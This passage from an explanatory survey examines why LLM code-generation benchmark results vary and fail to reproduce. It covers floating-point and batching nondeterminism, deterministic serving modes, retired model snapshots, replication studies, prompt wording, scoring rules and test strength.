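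FP32 removed most of the variation but needs about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

They also argue that numerical error adds variance when the temperature is above 0, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the two reasoning models answered each AIME problem 16 times in BF16, their average accuracies had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5 points across setups. Ordinary sampling could produce about that much variation. For example, if a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 12 of the 30 problems, and always solved or always failed each of the others, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points. With 64 answers per problem, the accuracy of one of the two models varied more in FP32 than in BF16.

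### Hosted models set to be deterministic

Researchers using hosted models can observe variation in the output but can't inspect the server. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Each model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, with 100 to 282 questions per set. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst runs.

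Atil and colleagues also report a gap of about 70 points between two rules for scoring the same ten runs. The first rule counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the second only if every run did. Mixtral scored 75% on college math by the first rule and 3% by the second, but no single run had either score.

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than GPT-4o on some question sets. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3.5 chose the same option in all ten runs on 89% of the college math questions, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o never wrote exactly the same text in all ten runs. Answer length may explain the difference, since Atil and colleagues found that longer answers were less stable across the models. Programs are usually longer than multiple-choice answers, so these results may understate the problem for code.

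Atil and colleagues could only guess why the hosted models' answers varied. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the optimizations that servers use, its answers were the same every time, which fits the batch explanation.

### Deterministic modes in serving software

Researchers who run a model themselves can now turn on vLLM's batch-invariant mode with a single setting instead of writing their own kernels. The mode is still in beta, but its developers have verified it on several dozen models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

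SGLang, another serving program, has a similar deterministic mode. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports tests of Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per condition. Normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs where deterministic mode produced one. Deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster attention kernels, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a larger slowdown for Llama 3 models, with up to 52% fewer tokens per second.

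*Vosti* (2026) points out that fixing the kernels isn't enough if the rest of the server still changes the inputs it passes to them. In an example from LMSYS, a server that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time receives two 6,000-token prompts. It reads all of the first prompt and fills the remaining space with 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of one user's prompt determines where the server splits the other's. SGLang's deterministic mode splits prompts only at fixed intervals.

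Other work tries to avoid slow kernels. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant versions of some common operations took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long as the standard ones. It instead pads batches to a fixed size, because most standard kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of that size. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then checks it with a fixed-size calculation and redoes any part that doesn't match.

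### The same output on different GPUs

Batch invariance makes a run repeatable on one machine, but a second team may have another type of GPU, which uses different kernels and rounds differently inside its matrix instructions. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs with greedy decoding and the same software. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the math and science problems in each benchmark got different answers on at least two of the GPU types. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%, but the small numerical differences that remained could occasionally change a token.

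The paper's own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition in the model's matrix multiplications and uses only basic instructions that round identically on all three GPUs. It eliminated the differences in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other, one problem still differed because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't replace. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

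The prompt itself can also change between runs. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used a different prompt. In one comparison, this changed the answers to as many as 37.6% of problems that otherwise matched. The change looked like a hardware effect until Cooper and colleagues held the date constant.

### What researchers can control

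In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed parameter for one GPT-4 and one GPT-3.5 snapshot to make outputs more repeatable. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so sampling at temperature 1 can pick the same tokens again. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs". At temperature 0 there are no random draws to fix, and a seed doesn't prevent rounding errors from changing which token is most probable.

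Responses also came with a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If it changes, the outputs may change too. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that two requests had the same batch size, so their outputs may still differ. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated.

Newer hosted models offer even less control. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests that use reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning. Anthropic also tells developers to omit these settings for Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers therefore can't request greedy decoding from these models.

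| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated snapshot, where the provider offers one | Fixed, if the researcher keeps the files |
| Temperature and top-p | Only on some models | Yes |
| Seed | Best effort, where available | Yes, and exact in a deterministic mode |
| Batch size | No | Yes, for example one request at a time |
| Number format, software and GPU type | No | Yes |

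### A repeatable run is still one draw

Suppose a researcher runs the earlier three-task Codex evaluation with seed 42 on a fully deterministic server. If the score is 33%, every rerun will also score 33%, and the standard deviation across reruns will be zero. But about a quarter of other seeds would give a different score, so the prediction noise is just as large as before, even though reruns with a fixed seed don't show it.

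With greedy decoding, a deterministic server always returns the same program for a task, but a different GPU or batch size could make the model pick the other of two nearly tied tokens and produce a program that fails. Neither setup is more correct than the other. Rerunning a hosted model at temperature 0 is also a poor way to measure run-to-run noise, because the variation depends on the server's traffic. Ten runs at a quiet hour might agree almost perfectly even if the model's results vary widely at temperature 1.

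Exact repeatability lets a developer reproduce a failure while looking for its cause, and lets an auditor check that a model produced a recorded answer. To estimate how much a score varies, however, a researcher needs runs with different seeds. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars where there is enough computing power, and FP32 for studies that make only one greedy run. On a deterministic server, ten runs with ten recorded seeds show how much the score varies, and another team with the same setup can repeat each run exactly.

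## Model updates, retired models and failed reproductions

Recorded seeds and a deterministic server help only if another team can still run the same model, which is often impossible with hosted models. When researchers reran older studies on whatever version was available, some scores moved by more than 20 points, far more than ordinary run-to-run noise. It is usually hard to tell how much of such a change came from the model, because the scripts or the scoring software changed as well.

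### General names, snapshots and retirement

A snapshot's name includes its date. For example, gpt-4-0613 is the GPT-4 snapshot from June 13, 2023, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 is the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot from January 25, 2024. OpenAI promises not to change a snapshot but eventually retires it.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of model retirements, gives these shutdown dates:

| Snapshot | General name that last pointed to it | Shutdown date |
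|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | | September 13, 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | | September 13, 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | | September 28, 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | gpt-3.5-turbo | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | gpt-4 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | gpt-4-turbo | October 23, 2026 |

By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 among the models awaiting shutdown. The community-run site endoflife.date, which tracks when software support ends, also gives October 23 as the end date for both. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Microsoft has also hosted OpenAI's snapshots, under slightly different names (such as gpt-35-turbo, version 0613) and with its own retirement dates. But most researchers can no longer repeat a GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 study on the model it tested. OpenAI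 suggests replacing gpt-4-0613 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model.

Newer snapshots may not last as long as older ones. OpenAI kept gpt-4-0613 available for 40 months, but the first GPT-5 snapshot, dated August 7, 2025, shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. The remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI announced this three months ahead, although its policy is normally to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. If a study takes a year to appear in print, other teams may have only a few months left to rerun it.

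The official lists can also be confusing. A user replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* on the company's forum pointed out that it mixed general model names with snapshots. The notice also listed gpt-4-1106-preview for shutdown in October 2026, although that snapshot had already been retired in March.

### The same open-weight model on different hosts

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that researchers have already downloaded. But many researchers use these models through a hosting company, and two hosts can return different answers under the same model name.

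The same model can give different results on different hosts. One reason is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. Real methods choose the values more carefully, but they still alter most of the weights. Hosts can also differ in the chat template, which is the text and markers they put around a user's prompt. A model that receives an unfamiliar template may follow instructions less well. The serving software also determines the kernels, the default temperature and the maximum length of an answer. A host's choices affect every run in the same way, so rerunning a study on one host will not reveal their effect.

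Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 on Python tasks. They ran Qwen2 through Replicate and Qwen2.5 through OpenRouter. Qwen2.5 scored 37.7% on average, against 35.9% for Qwen2. The change of hosting service could have caused this difference or hidden a larger one.

### GPT-4's code between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The coding test used the 50 newest problems that LeetCode rated easy. The researchers asked for only the code and sent each response unchanged to LeetCode's automatic judge. They counted a response as "directly executable" if it was valid Python and passed the tests.

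GPT-4's share of such responses fell from 52.0% in March to 10.0% in June. The June version put triple quotes before and after its code, which is how chat programs mark text for display as code. To the judge, they were a syntax error. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the programs again:

| | March, unchanged | March, code only | June, unchanged | June, code only |
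|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 52% | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 46% | 2% | 48% |

The table suggests that the headline result reflects a change in GPT-4's behavior, not a loss of programming ability. With the quotes removed, GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, compared with 26 in March. Some of that gain could be chance with so few problems, but there is no sign of a decline. Extracting the code before testing it would have shown an improvement from the same responses.

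Chen, Zaharia and Zou acknowledge that the code became more correct, but they count the change as a problem because the prompt had asked for code only. That judgment is reasonable for a developer whose software runs the responses directly, but it is less relevant to a study of which model writes better programs.

A formatting change can also make a model look better. In a test that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, so the surrounding software couldn't read it.

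In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version usually provided, but the June version's answers averaged 3.9 characters. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the gap was much smaller (59.6% against 51.0%). Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, so it would have scored about 50% whatever its ability. The experiment therefore can't show whether the June version could still have solved the problems by working through the steps.

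In the paper's test of GPT-3.5 on a survey of opinion questions, the update changed many more answers than rerunning either version did. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed. Two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version to 7.0%.

### Six Java algorithms, half a year later

Other updates made less difference, or the difference depended on how researchers tested for it. In *Analysis of Code and Test-Code generated by Large Language Models*, Beer, Feix and colleagues (2024) repeated the study from a spring 2023 bachelor's thesis about half a year later. They asked ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works inside a code editor, to write six textbook algorithms in Java. Each tool produced 50 programs per algorithm.

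When Beer and colleagues pooled all the programs, ChatGPT's share of correct ones had changed significantly, while Copilot's had barely changed. When they instead compared each algorithm's average with its earlier average, they found no significant change for either tool.

The two analyses disagree mainly because of a single algorithm, on which ChatGPT improved by 70%. If this means percentage points, that algorithm alone would raise the average over all six by nearly 12 points. The pooled analysis included this outlier, while the comparison by algorithm left it out. The pooled analysis also treated the 50 programs for each algorithm as independent evidence, although they all depend on how well ChatGPT handles that algorithm.

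The other analysis is also inconclusive. Even if all five remaining algorithms changed in the same direction, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The results support the claim that ChatGPT got much better at one algorithm, but not that its Java improved in general.

Beer and colleagues also checked the code against style rules, such as a limit of 120 characters per line. The share of Copilot's lines that complied rose from 94.07% to 98.05%, while ChatGPT's stayed at about 98%.

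### Copilot's security scenarios

In 2022, Pearce and colleagues published a study of how often Copilot suggests insecure code. They gave it unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a known type of vulnerability. In one, Copilot had to complete a program that sends a network request to an address that a user types in. If the program passes the address on without checking it, an attacker can add their own commands.

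*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of this study with a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% (209 of 572) to 27.25% (112 of 411). These totals cover 29 scenarios, but some scenarios contributed many more suggestions than others, and the number per scenario changed between the studies. One scenario had 25 suggestions in the original and one in the replication. If every scenario is weighted equally, the published counts give a fall from 40% to 21%, about twice as large.

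The vulnerability rate fell in 19 individual scenarios, rose in nine and stayed at zero in one. It rose from 29% to 61% across the three scenarios on loading untrusted data, and fell from 20% to zero across the three on hard-coded passwords.

Both Copilot and the measurement had changed between the two studies. GitHub announced in February 2023 that it had added a filter to Copilot against insecure patterns, including passwords written into the code. Both studies used CodeQL, a program that searches code for vulnerabilities, but in different versions. The original study's custom searches for hard-coded passwords no longer worked in the newer version, so Majdinasab and colleagues used other searches, and they name the new CodeQL version as one reason for the improvement. The filter and the different searches could each have reduced the count, and we can't separate their effects using the published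 numbers.

Majdinasab and colleagues also used a stricter rule for removing duplicate suggestions, and they couldn't find out which version of Copilot the original study had tested. In one scenario about storing passwords, the share of suggestions marked vulnerable fell from 18 of 20 to none of 10, partly because most of the new suggestions contained other errors and the researchers marked them as not vulnerable.

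### Eighty-five papers, five that could run

Angermeir and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether published results of this kind can be reproduced, examining 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences, ICSE and ASE. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. Two of those five reproduced in part, and none reproduced fully.

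The most common problem was missing materials. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided materials too incomplete to recover. Many also left out basic details of how the researchers had used the model:

| Detail | Papers that gave it, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Which model they used | 77 |
| The prompts, or templates for them | 50 |
| Temperature | 29 |
| How they handled the limit on prompt length | 22 |
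| Other sampling settings, such as top-p | 14 |

The eight papers that didn't identify a model used descriptions such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Even among the 18 most promising papers, the code for ten did not specify a model snapshot.

When Angermeir and colleagues tried to run the 18 studies, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified or conflicting versions of software libraries, each affecting six papers. Bugs and retired models affected five papers each, and some papers had several problems. Most of these problems would affect any study that relies on software, and only the retired models were specific to commercial LLMs.

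When OpenAI points a general model name to a different version, the script still runs and returns a score, so the change is harder to notice than a model's retirement, which is easy to notice because the request fails.

About half of the papers with ACM's "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements a year later. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, concluded that badges do not reliably mean that the code will run, though it found modest progress in recent years.

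### The five reruns

Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. From these runs, they estimated a range that should contain 95% of results. They considered a published value likely to be reproducible if it fell inside this range.

| Task | Reruns | Published values inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 15 | None |
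| Summarizing code | 30 | None |
| Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 30 | 5 of 26 |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | 30 | About two thirds |
| Parsing log files | 30 | 25 of 32 |

The code-translation study, by Pan and colleagues, had the largest gap between its reported and reproduced results. It reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. In 15 reruns, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%, and the best run reached 56%. For programs written in Go, the study reported 85.5%, while the range in the reruns was 50.1% to 54.5%.

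Pan and colleagues had not named a snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues used gpt-4-0613. Because the original materials didn't include a software environment for running the translated programs, they also had to build one, using the language versions given in the paper.

The log parser by Xiao and colleagues uses an LLM to sort a computer system's log messages into templates. The reruns covered two measures on 16 collections of logs, and 25 of the 32 published values fell within the range of the reruns. The other seven were close. For example, one published score for logs from Mac computers was 0.881, while the reruns ranged from 0.896 to 0.902.

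This example also shows a weakness in the criterion, which is easier to meet when results vary more between runs. The log parser's scores hardly varied, so a difference of 0.015 counted as a failure, while the vulnerability study's results varied so much that a wide range of published values would have passed. In one of its configurations, precision (the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real) ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs. The published value of 75.2% fell within that range, but 55% or 80% would have too. Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about calling this study reproducible.

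The study on code summaries had a more serious problem, because its conclusion changed. It had proposed adding extra information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns with gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, this still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. Most of the original experiments had used code-davinci-002, a Codex model that OpenAI had retired, so Angermeir and colleagues couldn't repeat them.

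### Noise, changed models or missing materials?

Repeated runs can show whether noise alone explains a failed reproduction. In the code-translation study, the reruns had a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points, estimated from the width of the 95% range. The published score for Python was about 28 points above the median of the reruns. Run-to-run noise would almost never produce a gap that large, so something else must have changed.

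The cause is much harder to identify. If Pan and colleagues used gpt-4-0314, the model changed between the original study and the reruns, which used gpt-4-0613. GPT-4's formatting also changed between these snapshots, and scripts written for the older one might have handled the new format badly. Nobody has tested this explanation. If Pan and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, the model snapshot was the same, and the cause is probably the rebuilt environment or the scripts. Until March 2026, a researcher could have measured the effect of the update by running both snapshots through the same scripts, but OpenAI's standard service now offers neither.

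Knowing the snapshot doesn't always explain why a rerun's scores differ. The paper on regular expressions reported using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, while the rerun used the January 2024 version. The change of model may have affected the scores, but so may the scoring code, which Angermeir and colleagues had to reconstruct from the documentation because the original was missing.

Rudyk and colleagues had a similar problem with a newer model. They repeated part of an earlier study of GPT-4o with the same temperature, the same kinds of prompts and the original tests. On the same 195 tasks, all three scores were lower than before:

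| Prompt | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Task with two examples | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Task with a request for step-by-step reasoning | 47.2% | 41.0% |

The average drop was 6.5 points. Noise is unlikely to explain it, because the replication's three runs scored 43.4%, 42.9% and 42.7% over all its prompts. The choice of tasks can't explain it either. Rudyk and colleagues excluded some tasks because they could not extract code from every answer, but removing the same tasks from the original data changed its scores by an average of only 0.07 points.

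The remaining possible explanations are the model version, the host and the handling of the answers. The name GPT-4o has covered several snapshots, and the replication accessed the model through OpenRouter. The three prompts still ranked in the same order, but the benefit of adding examples shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3.

Reproductions can succeed when the original materials survive. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated a study in which models fix faulty Python programs after receiving feedback, such as the output of failed tests. They had the original tasks, faulty programs, feedback and scoring scripts. GPT-4o repaired 55.6% of the programs (56.4% in the original study), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2% (60.8% in the original).

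These averages cover 394 tasks with four kinds of feedback each, so much of the noise cancels out. Smaller subsets of the results changed more. On the 164 HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o's success rate with test feedback fell from 85.6% in the original study to 78.7% in the replication. Test feedback had been the best kind for those tasks in the original study, but in the replication a plain request to fix the code did slightly better. GPT-4o's average fell by 3.4 points on HumanEval and rose by 1.7 on the other tasks, so the two changes largely offset each other in the overall score.

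Lalonde and colleagues had to leave out one of the original experiments, on several rounds of repair, because the original team had not published which 100 randomly chosen tasks it used. The Claude snapshot was also deprecated during the replication, so another team may not be able to repeat the Claude half of the comparison.

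## Prompt wording and scoring rules

A second team can repeat a study closely by using the original model, prompts and scripts, but the repeat then uses the same wording for each task and the same rules for deciding which answers are correct. It therefore can't show how much the score depends on those choices.

### One wording out of many

Benchmark authors choose one of many ways to describe a function to a model, sometimes carelessly. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) documents that the heading above the examples in HumanEval may be "Examples:", "For example:" or even "for examble:". Two prompts contain examples that don't match the function they ask for.

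A study with one prompt per task tests only one of many reasonable wordings. The spread between repeated runs of that prompt doesn't show how much the results would change with a different wording. Wang counts prompt formatting and answer extraction as possible sources of prediction noise, but researchers can observe their effect only by varying them.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for this uncertainty. For a fixed set of N tasks, V wordings and R runs per wording, a simplified version is

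$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task and wording}}}{N\,V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{N\,V\,R}$$

The first term covers wordings that raise or lower the score on all tasks, the second covers wordings that suit particular tasks, and the third covers noise between runs.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three variances are 0.0016, 0.04 and 0.0625, and researchers collect ten answers to each of 20 tasks. If they run one wording ten times, the score has a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. If they run ten wordings once each, the standard deviation falls to 2.6 points with the same number of answers. With one wording, they would also underestimate their uncertainty, because they would calculate a standard deviation of only 1.8 points from their reruns.

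Adding tasks doesn't reduce the error from using a single prompt and a single judge, because the first term doesn't contain N. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% confidence intervals narrowed as the number of tasks grew while this error stayed the same, so they contained the true value less often.

### Rewording prompts for early code models

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) made more than 30 kinds of small changes to prompts from HumanEval and MBPP, a set of beginner problems. They tested open models of the time with greedy decoding. Ten kinds of change altered the docstring, for example by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back.

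One task was to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. Given the original docstring, the model InCoder-6B correctly wrote `len(set(data)) == len(data)`. When the docstring had gone through translation, the model wrote `!=` instead of `==`, which always gives the wrong answer.

CodeGen-16B-mono solved 30.5% of HumanEval tasks with the original docstrings. It solved only 12.8% when it had to pass with all 50 altered versions of each docstring, five random versions for each of ten types of change. This worst-case score falls as researchers add more versions. A model with an independent 98% chance of passing each version would pass all 50 only 36% of the time.

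The published percentages correspond to 29 tasks that CodeGen-16B-mono solved with the original docstring but failed with at least one altered version, and another 29 that it failed with the original but solved with at least one altered version. Its average score across the versions may therefore have changed much less than the worst-case score suggests.

The ranking of two smaller CodeGen models depended on the measure. The 6-billion-parameter version scored higher than the 2-billion-parameter version with the original docstrings (26.2% against 23.2%) but lower on the worst-case measure (10.4% against 12.2%). These gaps amount to only five and three tasks, so neither ranking is reliable.

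### Rewording prompts for newer models

Thureck and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on each of five versions of HumanEval, at the default settings. Three versions put the original text into a consistent layout, using JSON, YAML or Markdown. For the fifth, Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, rewrote the docstrings to make them clearer.

| Version | Average pass rate | Tasks solved in all ten runs | Tasks failed in all ten runs |
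|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten by Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

The first four versions differ by at most 2.8 points. With ten runs each, the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of at most about 0.75 points from prediction noise, so the layout probably had a small effect on these tasks. With one run each, the noise could be as large as the effect.

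GPT-4o did much worse on the rewritten version than on the original, failing 30 tasks in all ten runs compared with six. Wording alone may not explain the difference. The paper treats all five versions as equivalent in meaning, but such consistent failures suggest that Mistral-7B left out or changed details that some tasks needed.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* varied three parts of the prompt: the output format (free text, JSON or XML), the role given to the model, and how urgent the request sounded. The researchers tested all 27 combinations on HumanEval+ with five OpenAI models and compared each score with a prediction that added up the separate effects of the three parts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 3 to 12 points below this prediction when all three parts changed together. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini showed little sign of this shortfall, and the reasoning model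 o3-mini did better when it had to use a structured format.

The smaller of these effects could be noise. Each effect combines five scores, with the baseline counted twice, so its standard deviation is 2.8 times that of a single score. If each score has an error of about one point, the effect has an error of nearly three, which would not easily explain the largest effect, 12.2 points for GPT-4o-mini.

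Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report much larger drops on HumanEval:

| Change to the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 37.2% |
| Extra quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around it | 36.8% | 30.7% |
| Added role, emotional appeal or explanation | 40.2% | 17.8% |
| Typos, split words and similar damage | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about wording because the models copied the damage into their programs, for example by writing `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python can't run. Wang and colleagues had avoided this by protecting the names of functions and variables. The other rows are more informative. Llama stayed ahead throughout, but its lead ranged from 6 to 22 points.

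Both models' scores on the unchanged prompts are surprisingly low. In the runs by Li and colleagues, even GPT-3.5 did much better on the same tasks with stricter tests. The scoring software may have rejected some working programs, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

Other evidence suggests that rewording matters less. *EVALOOOP* (2025), which measures how consistently models keep solving programming tasks, found that scores changed across five prompt variants but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typos quickly made the code generated by four models less similar to the original, while synonyms and paraphrases had less effect. It didn't check whether the code was correct, so its results don't show how much scores would change.

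### Dividing the variation among its sources

Several 2026 studies estimate how much variation comes from prompts, mostly on tasks other than programming. Romanou and colleagues separated a question's difficulty from the effect of altering its prompt. If a model answers a question correctly with a share p of the altered prompts, that question adds p(1 − p) to the prompt variance. A question with p = 0.5 adds 0.25, and one that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing.

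By this measure, prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits because each prompt had only one run, so any noise between runs counted as an effect of the prompt. They also depend on how heavily the prompts were altered. The default typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of alteration, which produces far more typos than a careful researcher's prompts would contain.

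In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They repeated each of ten prompts to collect 100 answers per prompt from each model. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
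| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The same answers give very different shares depending on what the researchers measure. Some prompts also did more than reword the request. One gave the model a creative persona and another told it to avoid common ideas, so a large effect on originality is unsurprising.

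Messing found a much smaller prompt effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. All effects involving prompts together made up 2.7% of the variance in the average score, while differences between questions made up about 80%. These shares aren't directly comparable with those of Haase and colleagues, who divided the variance of single answers instead of averages. None of the three studies gives a share that can be applied to code, so researchers would have to measure it on their own tasks.

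### When the scorer creates the prompt effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on the science questions in ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read Gemma-2's full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

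Model rankings also became more stable across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open-weight models. On math problems, however, the automatic scorer was already about as stable as the model judge (0.96 for both), because it could recognize different ways of writing the same expression.

Unit tests have a similar advantage, but the script that extracts the program from the model's response can be as rigid as the multiple-choice scoring.

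### Extracting the program

GPT-4o sometimes put Markdown markers around its code even though Thureck and colleagues had asked for only the function. Their script removed the markers and took the first solution if a response contained several. Another script might take the last one, which could be a corrected version. A script that doesn't remove markers can fail nearly every answer, as happened when GPT-4 put triple quotes around its code in June 2023.

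Asking for JSON can also introduce formatting errors. JSON writes a line break inside a string as `\n`. Models sometimes add a second backslash, so the extracted program contains the characters `\n` where the line breaks should be, and Python can't run it. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports pass rates near zero when the evaluation script doesn't correct this. Its script tries several extraction methods in turn and records which one worked, so the researchers can separate formatting failures from programming failures.

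### Too few tests

EvalPlus, the system behind HumanEval+, is the standard demonstration that weak tests inflate scores. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced it in 2023 and reports an average of 9.6 tests per task in HumanEval, compared with 764.1 in HumanEval+. For the extra tests, ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs for each task, and a program then made many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution provided the correct output for each input.

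One task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then put them into a Python set, which doesn't guarantee any order. The original tests used small examples such as 2 and 3, which happened to come out in the right order. The new tests caught the error with 1, 6 and 8, which came out as 8, 1, 6.

Across 26 models, the stricter tests in HumanEval+ lowered pass@k by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. They also changed the ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+, because the weaker tests had inflated ChatGPT's score more than theirs.

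The number of tests matters less than which errors they catch. A reduced version of HumanEval+ has only 16.1 tests per task but is almost as effective as the full version, because it keeps tests that cover different parts of the code or catch known errors.

More tests can make the scoring less fair if the task description is vague. "Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" excluded inputs that the reference solution wasn't meant to handle, and found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. A stricter test based on a wrong solution, or on a requirement missing from the prompt, would reject good programs. One MBPP+ task did this by asking for the maximum value but expecting the largest integer.

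### Time limits and library versions

A time limit stops programs that would otherwise run forever, but it can also reject correct programs that are slow. For one HumanEval task, 24 of the 40 programs that GPT-4o wrote from the original, JSON, Markdown and YAML prompts took between 1.8 and 17.43 seconds to test. Under the three-second limit that Ouyang and colleagues used, the slowest of these would fail even if their output were correct. A program that needs 2.5 seconds might pass on one computer and fail on a slower or busier one. Having no limit is still impractical, because a program for another task ran for 31 minutes before it used up the computer's memory.

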